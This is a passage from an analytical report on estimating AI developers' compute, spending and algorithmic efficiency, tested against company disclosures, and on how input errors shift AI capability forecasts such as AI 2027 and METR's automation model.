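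Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's bill was low for its electric capacity because its spending rose late in 2025, and figures from the prospectus can also be used to check this. Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second, 2.1 times as much. But if OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate to the size that Epoch AI estimates, its average fleet was also 2.1 times as large in the second half as in the first. Anthropic's late increase therefore does little to explain its low bill, unless most of the increase came in the last few months. Cheaper chips, or an OpenAI memo that exaggerated Anthropic's capacity, are better explanations.

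The next table compares several other outside figures for Anthropic with what the company later disclosed.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later disclosure | Error of the earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute spending, 2025 | About $6.5 billion | $7.33 billion | 11% too low |
| Compute spending, first half of 2026 | About $9 billion | $8.95 billion | Under 1% too high |
| Revenue, 2025 | About $4.7 billion | Almost $4.6 billion | 2% too high |
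| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 2% too high |
| Employees, September 2025 | 2,300 | 1,960 | 17% too high |
| Compute commitments | $782–807 billion | $895.4 billion | 10–13% too low |

The $9 billion is the sum of two quarterly figures for Anthropic's compute spending. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that this spending would double from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The actual amounts were about $3.4 billion and $5.6 billion, so the total was more accurate than either quarterly figure. The revenue figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, which reported a leaked company projection in November 2025, and from OnlyCFO, which collected press reports in June 2026.

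Four of the six earlier figures came from press reports that probably relied on people or documents inside the company. If a leaked number comes from the same accounts as the filing, a match shows that the leak was genuine but is weak evidence that outsiders can estimate something nobody has leaked. The headcount and the commitments are better tests of outside work, and they have two of the three largest errors in the table. Even the commitments figure was a sum of deals that Anthropic itself had described, and the company may have signed more before it published a total.

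Figures about the past were also much more accurate than projections. The leak that was within 2% for 2025 projected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of that year alone.

The prospectus gives neither chips nor gigawatts, so it allows only an indirect check on the number of chips. Anthropic's bill of about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026 would pay for 780,000 H100e at $2 an hour. That is below Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end of 2025, which starts at 842,000. For the median of 1.19 million to be correct, Anthropic must have paid no more than about $1.31 an hour. That price is plausible, since newer chips are more cost-effective and Anthropic uses many of Amazon's cheaper ones. But whether the estimate of Anthropic's chips is right depends on a price that outsiders cannot check.

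### Other companies and models

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, but two sources support the $16 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies $16.7 billion for 2025, or $14 to $20 billion if he was rounding. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes leaked audited accounts showing that OpenAI's total costs for 2025 were $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. That would be up to $17 billion, but OpenAI may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute, and it also rented chips from other companies.

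Anthropic's contract to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month was disclosed in SpaceX's filing before Anthropic had published anything, according to OnlyCFO. Outsiders can learn one company's costs from another's income in this way. The figure was soon outdated. By October, Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware.

The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai didn't test an earlier estimate for either company, and the cost of their final runs is still an estimate. Denain and Wu argue that the results show their finding for OpenAI was not a fluke. The results make it more likely that final runs usually account for less than half of spending. But the shares for MiniMax and Z.ai depend on the same utilisation and price assumptions, so they are not two independent confirmations. Actual utilisation would have to be less than half of what Denain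 and Wu assumed for final runs to make up most of MiniMax's spending.

There are even fewer tests for the training compute of closed models. GPT-4 still has no official figure, so outsiders can only compare estimates with the leak, which gave 13 trillion training tokens. The 2023 reconstruction from scaling rules first gave 28 trillion, about twice the leaked figure, and then a supposedly more realistic 2 trillion, which is too low by a factor of 6.5 if the leak is right.

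Revisions by the same estimator are weaker evidence of accuracy than disclosures. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Its September figures were 1.74 million and 615,000. The estimates were stable, but both sets could contain the same mistake.

### Larger tests on open models

*Hugging Carbon* reports a much larger test, but of carbon emissions instead of compute. Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with the emissions that developers disclosed for 292 models. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the disclosed figure, and 82% were within a factor of 3. They estimated 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 8,930 disclosed, and 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, compared with 1,900 disclosed.

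These success rates are slightly too high. The team excluded disclosures it considered unreliable, then removed the 5% of cases with the largest errors and the 5% with the smallest. Putting those two 5% groups back would lower the rates to about 72% and 79%, so a factor of 3 would have been too narrow for a 90% interval. Epoch AI's "confident" class uses the same factor for training compute, but this result doesn't show that the class is too narrow, because emissions also depend on electricity sources and other inputs.

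The team also hid some of the known information about models and estimated their emissions again. When only the training FLOP remained, 90% of the new estimates were within a factor of about 1.2 of the originals. This agreement is much closer than the agreement with disclosed emissions because the test compares the method with itself. It measures the error added by missing information, but not errors that affect both estimates.

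Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023. All 24 historical counts fell inside its 90% intervals, when two or three misses would have been normal. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. In four of the 24 cases, the count was zero and the simulated interval contained only zero. The historical counts also came from Epoch AI's database, which contains estimates as well as disclosed figures. A forecast for 2025 was a fairer test. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year, and Epoch AI had listed 33 by the middle of it.

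### How much the tests can prove

A handful of successes can't establish that 90% intervals are reliable. An estimator whose intervals contain the truth 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row, and one whose intervals contain it only 70% of the time still has a 17% chance. The six Anthropic comparisons in the table are also weaker evidence than six independent tests, because they all concern one company, and press reports about it may be unusually good.

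The companies that disclose figures are not typical either. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts to sell shares, and all three rent most of their computing power, so its cost appears as a bill. Google and Meta have been listed for years, but their accounts don't separate the AI labs from the rest of the company. Disclosure is also rare among open models. *Hugging Carbon* found that less than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, come with any energy or emissions figures.

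Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing until next year. The prospectus could show how much OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, and perhaps how it split that spending between research and serving customers. It probably won't show how many FLOP were used to train GPT-4.5, unless OpenAI discloses much more about its models than Anthropic did.

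## Which inputs have to be measured because they cannot be inferred?

Outsiders can estimate much about a developer from its chips, bills and electricity use. They can infer much less from its models' performance, because better performance can come from more compute or better methods, and test results don't show which. To tell the two apart, forecasters need direct measurements, or at least estimates from evidence independent of performance.

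### The identification problem

Many forecasts treat a model's performance as a result of its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new model performs as well as an older one would have with 30 times as much training compute. The developer might have used 10 times as much compute and tripled efficiency, or used 3 times as much and raised efficiency tenfold. Any two numbers whose product is 30 fit the results equally well, including 30 and 1. Further tests of the two models would make the estimate of 30 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it between compute and efficiency. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind can't determine which explanation is right.

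An increase of this size is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year and efficiency grows 2 to 6 times a year. Together, these rates would multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 every year.

The division matters once one of the two inputs starts growing at a different rate. If the developer can't get more chips for its next model but its methods keep improving at the same pace, effective compute triples under one division and grows tenfold under the other.

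*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress with the way economists measure productivity. Economists work out how much of a country's growth comes from additional labour and capital, and attribute the rest to productivity. Similarly, forecasters attribute to algorithmic progress whatever improvement remains after they have accounted for compute. Any error in the compute estimate therefore causes an opposite error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. For example, estimates of Grok 4's training compute range from 2.6 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a forecaster who uses the higher figure will credit xAI with about half the efficiency gain that the lower figure would imply.

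If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the error cancels out of the growth rates. This doesn't help much in practice, because estimates tend to be least certain for the newest models.

### Circular estimates of compute

Comparing test scores can give a reasonable guess of a single model's training compute, but that guess can't be used to separate compute from efficiency.

Suppose reference models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 60% on a test, and those trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP score 70%. A developer that doesn't disclose its compute then trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that are three times as efficient, and the model scores 70%. An estimator who sees only the score concludes that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On a graph of scores against compute, the new model then lies on the curve for the reference models, so compute seems to explain the score completely and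 methods seem not to have improved. Adding twenty more models estimated this way would make the curve look more convincing but provide no further evidence for it.

Epoch AI therefore tells users of its database to exclude such estimates from any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute. The database has a field for the estimation method, so users can filter them out. People can still easily include them by accident, since someone who copies a number into another dataset may not copy the method with it.

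Estimating GPT-4.5's training compute from its test scores assumes that it was as efficient as the reference models. If the middle of the range estimated from hardware is right, GPT-4.5 needed 3.6 times as much compute as the reference models would have needed for the same scores.

### How often are compute and performance both known?

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from trends in the public record, but found that this would need strong additional assumptions. The paper instead audits that record up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. The table shows how many have an estimate of training compute and how many have a time horizon from METR, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

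| Type of system | Both figures | Training compute only | METR time horizon only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none of them has a METR time horizon. Only seven systems have both, so a forecaster has just those seven for estimating how the time horizon depends on compute.

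The seven systems are a small sample and not a random one, because whether outsiders know a model's training compute depends on its developer's disclosure practice, whether the weights are open, and the year of release. Costa points out that the seven are clustered in time, and that treating the missing figures as missing at random would ignore the pattern in what developers disclose.

Missing figures can bias an estimate in a predictable direction. Suppose developers mostly disclose training compute when they have used a lot of it. Two models get the same score, but one was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which its developer disclosed, and the other with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which its developer kept secret. An outsider sees only the first figure and overestimates the compute needed to reach that score. Collecting more disclosed figures won't remove the bias as long as they come from the same kind of developer.

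Costa also found problems with the performance measurements. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and seven systems have results from both versions. Among those seven, if one system's time horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is typically 2.3 times the other's on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change in tasks for faster progress. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative measurements in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

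The audit is a single-author preprint that covers a selected sample of 62 systems. Costa chose them partly because they had the records the original forecast needed, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The share of closed systems without compute estimates could therefore be quite different among all releases. The audit also covers only public evidence, so developers may be able to do this analysis privately with much better data.

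The number of usable systems could also be smaller than seven, because the compute figures come largely from Epoch AI's database, and any that Epoch AI inferred from test scores would have to be dropped. The exact counts matter less than the pattern, which is plausible given what developers are known to publish. Outsiders know most about the inputs of open models, while METR has mainly tested closed ones.

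### How fast does algorithmic efficiency improve?

Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 2 times a year to 60 times a year, partly because compute data is scarce and partly because the estimates measure different things.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. This method works well when researchers know the compute used to train every model they compare.

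**About 3 times a year** is the usual figure for language models, and it comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predict two standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula in which the loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = *E* + *A* / (*q*_N × *N*)^*α* + *B* / (*q*_D × *D*)^*β*

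Here *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. The factors *q*_N and *q*_D measure how well developers use parameters and data, and both grow at a steady rate. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14), so efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. This estimate covers only pretraining and doesn't separate better algorithms from better data.

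The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows why this can distort the result. Suppose that compute really grows tenfold and efficiency threefold over some period, as in the earlier example, but that at any one time the developer with the best methods also has the most chips. It uses 4 times as much compute as its rival and is twice as efficient, so it has 8 times the effective compute.

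A researcher who assumes that the two developers' methods are equally good will attribute the whole gap to compute and conclude that 4 times the compute has the effect of 8 times. By the same reasoning, 10 times the compute has the effect of about 32 times (10^1.5). That is more than the 30-fold improvement the researcher is trying to explain, so methods appear not to have improved. If developers with better methods use less compute than their rivals, the researcher overestimates how much methods have improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 study, calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating.

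**About 6 times a year** is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. The slope was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. This is a sound way to separate *k* from *b*, because models in a family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute, so any difference in performance should come from compute.

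They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using only the Llama 2 models would give a factor of 4 a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models would give 20. Across the families, the estimates range from 1 to 50. The team distrusts the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

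Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates that catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to match an earlier model by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and fitted a separate trend line for each of 12 capability levels. The median rate was 16× per year and a weighted average was 57×, but the rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×.

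Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the output of the model they are trying to match. Epoch AI's article gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on BERT's output, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to copy. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for forecasting how soon smaller developers could match today's best models, but not for forecasting the best models themselves.

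By a rough calculation, a forecaster who confuses the two will overestimate growth in effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 16- to 60-fold, effective compute grows 80- to 300-fold. But on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, which at the average slope corresponds to only about a 26-fold increase in compute.

Missing and mistaken compute figures affect Scher's results. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at one of the levels, but it has no good compute estimate, so Grok 3, which had a very large training run, took its place. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, so the data appear to show enormous progress in that time. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed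 at 16.

An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year, because the database had incorrect compute figures for a couple of models. The method selects the model with the least compute at each level, so it is likely to select a model whose compute has been underestimated.

### When efficiency itself depends on compute

The estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes about 2.6 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute, even without any new invention.

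If the pattern continued while compute grew 5-fold a year, larger training runs alone would roughly double measured efficiency every year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, the period the 2024 study covered, or about 3,400-fold in total. They attribute 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which matter more at larger scale.

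As Epoch AI's article points out, these results rely on a long extrapolation, from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to estimates that extend to 10²³ FLOP. They also leave out post-training and rely on other research for the effect of better data.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, however, some of the efficiency gain would disappear without further growth in compute. This is a worse problem than not knowing how to divide 30 into two factors, because it means that projecting efficiency and compute separately makes little sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if developers have enough training compute to use them. To find out how close reality is to this case, researchers would have to train old and new designs at much larger scales, because they can't infer it from the scores of finished models.

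Epoch AI's article estimates that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Its author says that this guess could change from day to day. The range is more useful than the central figure, and a forecast that depends on efficiency growing exactly 3-fold or 10-fold a year deserves little confidence.

### What should be measured first?

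Better data on an input is most valuable when the input strongly affects the forecast, its current estimate is very uncertain, and outsiders cannot estimate it independently. The first two conditions determine how much uncertainty the input adds to the forecast. If the input is uncertain by a factor of *u*, and the forecast varies with the input to the power *s*, the forecast is uncertain by a factor of *u*^*s*.

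Estimates of OpenAI's staff differ by a factor of two, but with a labour exponent of one third, this changes estimated research output by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Training compute has an exponent of 1 in the formula for effective compute, so a tenfold uncertainty in training compute makes effective compute uncertain by the same factor.

An independent route to an input is a way of estimating it without using the quantity the forecaster wants to explain. Electricity use, for example, is an independent route to a developer's compute. If the forecast is about test scores, estimating training compute from those scores is not independent. The table applies the three conditions to a forecast of capability.

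| Input | Effect on the forecast | Present uncertainty | Independent route | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Large, and needed to calculate efficiency | Often a factor of 10 or more either way for closed models | Hardware evidence for a few models | Highest |
| Allocation of compute | Large, since it determines how much research a developer can do | Final training runs took 10 to 23% of research compute spending at three companies; little is known about others | Company accounts, which show money and not FLOP | High |
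| Algorithmic efficiency | Large | 2 to 50 times a year | Controlled training runs | High, but only after training compute |
| Research staff | Modest while people do most of the work | A factor of 2 for OpenAI | Filings, press reports and online profiles | Low |
| Tokens processed | Small | 10 to 100 trillion a day for OpenAI | Revenue, chips and electricity | Low |

Training compute is the first input to measure because a single figure for it also narrows the estimate of efficiency. If forecasters knew that compute had grown tenfold in the earlier example, they could infer that efficiency had grown threefold. Efficiency is harder to measure directly, even for the developer, because doing so requires training several models that differ only in size or method.

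The order would be different for another question. Someone who wants to know how many people a faulty model could affect needs figures for users and requests far more than for training compute. Staff would also matter more if AI systems did most of the research, but the useful figure would then be how much work the AI does, not the headcount.

### Proposals for better reporting

Some of the missing data could be collected without developers' help. If METR or another organisation measured time horizons for the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample, the number of systems with both figures would rise from 7 to 42. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a panel of open-weight models for similar purposes. The results would show how performance depends on compute among open models, though closed developers may get more or less performance from each FLOP.

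Other figures have to come from the companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI research automation, four of which cover inputs discussed here. They rated each measure by how easily companies could report it and how sensitive the information is.

| Measure | Ease of reporting | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly improvement in compute efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
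| Number of researchers and their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute used for each activity | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

Compute by activity would be the most useful of the four proposed measures for forecasters. It would divide a company's FLOP among the stages of training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of AI and serving customers. Companies probably already track most of this to control costs and plan capacity, so the main work would be agreeing on categories. The proposal has no separate measure for tokens, but the compute used to serve customers would give outsiders a better idea of deployment volume than they have now.

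Developers have a reason to keep these figures secret. Anyone can see how well a model performs, so a competitor who also learns its training compute can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. Forecasters need the compute figure to make the same inference.

Developers could compromise by publishing less precise figures, or by publishing them later. If a developer said that a training run took between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the geometric midpoint of that range would be within a factor of about 1.7 of the true value, compared with the factor of 10 or 31 that Epoch AI allows for many closed models. A figure published a year late would be less useful to competitors, but forecasters could still use it to separate the effects of compute and efficiency on past progress. They would have to keep estimating compute for the newest models.

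Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Totals keep each company's figure confidential only if enough companies take part, because with just two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An industry total also wouldn't help forecasters explain why one developer's models are better than another's.

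Security is a weaker reason to withhold total training compute than to withhold details. A list of which data centres hold which models could help an attacker choose a target, but a rounded total for a training run completed last year would be of little use. OpenAI cited safety and competition when it withheld GPT-4's training compute, dataset and training method, but forecasters don't need the dataset or the method.

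Companies could also game the figures. A developer that wants to look efficient could train a large teacher model, distil it into a smaller one and report only the smaller model's compute. For Gemma 3 12B, including the teacher raises the total more than fourfold. A company worried about regulation could label its AI researchers' compute as evaluation. Legal thresholds for training compute also give developers a reason to leave compute out of their totals. Any reporting scheme therefore needs to specify what counts, including failed runs, synthetic data and teacher models.

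Another problem with voluntary reporting is that companies can choose when to take part. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to be more willing than lagging ones to report efficiency gains. Forecasters would then have more data, but with the same kind of bias as Costa's sample. Rough figures from every large developer would therefore be more valuable than precise figures from a few volunteers.

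Outsiders can partly check what companies report. The compute for all activities can't exceed what the developer's chips can deliver, and outsiders can estimate that limit from electricity, spending and chip sales. This would expose a large error in the total, but detecting whether a company had moved compute from one category to another would require access to its own records. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol.

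## How far do errors in the inputs move a capability forecast?

Many capability forecasts predict when a quantity such as training compute will reach some threshold. A starting value that is wrong by a factor of 10 may shift the predicted date less than one would expect, because a quantity that grows fivefold a year grows tenfold in about 17 months.

Suppose that training compute starts at *x*₀ and grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it is *x*₀ × *g*^*t*, so it reaches a threshold *T* after

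*t* = ln(*T* / *x*₀) / ln *g*

If the true starting value is *k* times smaller than the forecaster thought, *T* / *x*₀ is *k* times larger, which adds ln *k* to the numerator. The date therefore moves back by

shift = ln *k* / ln *g* years

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a starting value that is wrong by a factor of k moves the forecast date by ln k / ln 5 years. A factor of 3 moves it by about 8 months, a factor of 10 by 17 months, and a factor of 31, Epoch AI's allowance for "speculative" entries, by 26 months. The shift doesn't depend on the compute threshold, so it is the same whether the forecast date is two years away or ten.

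An error in the compute estimates sometimes cancels completely. If the threshold is 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run, the forecast date depends only on the growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates METR's time horizons to find how much effective compute an automated coder would need. If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, today's value and the requirement would both be too high by that factor, so the date would also not change. The error remains when a forecaster uses a fixed number of FLOP from another source as the requirement, such as an estimate based on the human brain.

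The formula also works for errors in measured performance. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a possible correction that would cut the 50% time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling. If the horizon doubles every four months, that moves the forecast date two months later, and a 60% cut moves it about five months later.

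### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the required increase is larger. A thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years at fivefold annual growth and 6.3 years at threefold growth. The next table gives the same comparison for other increases.

| Increase needed | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 3-fold growth | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
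| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.1 | 8 months |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 | 6.3 | 24 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 12.6 | 48 months |

Confusing threefold with fivefold annual growth shifts a forecast as much as a tenfold error in the starting value when the threshold is about 140 times the starting value, or three years away at fivefold growth. The growth error matters more only for thresholds further away than this. If the starting value is off by threefold instead, the two errors have equal effects when the threshold is about a year and a half away at fivefold growth.

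Even a fairly well-measured growth rate leaves some doubt about when training compute will reach a given level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the growth of training compute at fourfold to sixfold a year. A thousandfold increase takes 5.0 years at the lower rate and 3.9 at the higher.

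Errors in the starting value and in the growth rate are hard to separate in practice, because forecasters calculate both from the same estimates. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through just two models, GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶. Growth is then 3.9-fold a year, and the line reaches 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP 5.1 years after Grok 4. If Grok 4 really took 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the hardware estimate, growth falls to 2.9-fold and the line takes 7.0 years to get there. With growth held at 3.9-fold, the lower starting value would add only six months. The other 17 months of delay come from the lower growth rate.

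Fitting the line to dozens of models reduces the effect of errors in individual estimates, but it still makes sense to recalculate growth without the newest and largest models and see how far the forecast date moves.

### Where the formula breaks

The shift formula assumes steady growth. Suppose instead that compute grows fivefold a year until the start of 2030, when a forecaster expects it to reach the threshold, and only 1.5-fold a year afterwards because developers run short of chips or money. If the true threshold is 10 times lower, compute reaches it 17 months earlier. If it is 10 times higher, compute reaches it ln 10 / ln 1.5 = 5.7 years later. A tenfold error in the threshold can therefore delay the date by four times as much as it can bring it forward.

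Forecasts of later dates are usually also less precise. The AI Futures Project notes that growth in compute and human labour is slower the further ahead it projects, which spreads the late dates over more years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend before 2030. Investors could change their minds well before any physical limit slows growth, so a forecaster can't assume that the formula will hold until then.

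The formula also fails if AI speeds up AI research. Growth then depends on how capable AI already is, and the strength of this feedback matters far more than the starting value. The AI Futures forecasters describe the feedback by how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes relative to the previous doubling. A ratio of 0.7 means each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, while a ratio of 1.2 means it takes 20% longer.

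If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at a ratio of 1.2. These ratios are close to the median settings of the team's *AI 2027* model and of its successor, if better research judgement is the only thing driving progress after full automation. The successor also includes growing compute, so its forecasts differ from the earlier model's by less than this example suggests. The team is very unsure of the ratio, and in 38% of its simulations each doubling is faster than the last.

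A third difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute a given capability requires. An error of a factor of *k* in this threshold moves the forecast date as far as the same error in the starting value. But starting values are rarely wrong by more than a factor of 31, whereas estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI can differ by many orders of magnitude. If compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of a million moves the date by 8.6 years.

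### What tests of the models found

Modellers can measure how much each input matters by changing it alone and rerunning the model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and that one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. A forecaster would have to misestimate today's training compute by a factor of about 500 trillion to cause the same 21-year shift.

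METR's alternative model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In it, AI does a growing share of research tasks, estimated at 25% to 50% at the start of 2026, and people do the rest. The median forecast for AI automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The result depends mostly on two parameters: how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and how much effective compute has to grow for AI to go from automating 50% of the tasks to 73%. METR estimates that growth at anywhere from 4.5-fold to 67-fold.

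The forecast date hardly changed when METR varied labour's share relative to compute from 12% to 35%, because both inputs grow quickly in the model. This is further evidence that better headcounts would do little to improve such forecasts.

METR's model looks more robust than the one it simplifies, partly because it treats future compute and staff as known. Each follows the same path in every simulation, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, so the spread of dates includes no uncertainty about either input. METR also says that the model took about 15 hours to make and that its parameter values are basically educated guesses.

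A forecast can depend heavily on an unknown threshold, as in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecasting method from 2023. It assumes that AI can automate science once a judge can't tell its scientific papers from human ones. The method then uses scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, to estimate the training compute this would take. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge to spot the difference, so the method includes a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the factor a median of 53, with a 70% chance of being between about 10 and 290. Those figures drew on an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls the factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model.

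In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis changed these settings and reported the results in *Now THIS is forecasting*. The table gives the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

| Change to the Direct Approach | Median before | Median after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 7 to 433 | 2033 | 2039 |
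| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| AI must fool the judge for 10 times as much text | 2033 | 2057 |
| Corrected scaling law, in a separate version of the model | 2054 | 2044 |

The forecast dates get later when human judges are better, because the AI then has to imitate scientists more closely, which requires a lower loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows. With the exponents that Google DeepMind published for its scaling law, reducing the avoidable part of the loss tenfold takes about three million times as much compute. A modest change in an assumption about human judges can therefore greatly change the estimate of how much compute is needed.

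The last row shows the effect of correcting an input rather than trying another guess. Researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed DeepMind's data and got different values for the scaling law. This lowered the compute required from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median date by ten years. If effective compute grew fivefold a year, a hundredfold change would move the date by less than three years. The ten-year shift implies that effective compute grows only about 1.6-fold a year around those dates, so this forecast, too, falls in the period of slow growth, when errors move the date most.

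Convergence Analysis found that changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model already accounts for transformative AI not having arrived by the time of the forecast. It also stresses that Epoch AI meant the approach as a theoretical framework, not a precise forecast.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting among other things to the weight it gave to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

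If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If each doubling takes 5% less time, this happens after 90 months, and if the doubling time is constant, it never happens. The starting value matters much less when doublings get shorter. With the 10% reduction, starting from 1 minute instead of 15 delays a horizon of ten working years by less than 3 months, compared with almost 18 months at a constant doubling time.

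Titotal also pointed out that many different curves fit the past data equally well, and that the model gave poor results when run backwards. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual arguments or tests against data.

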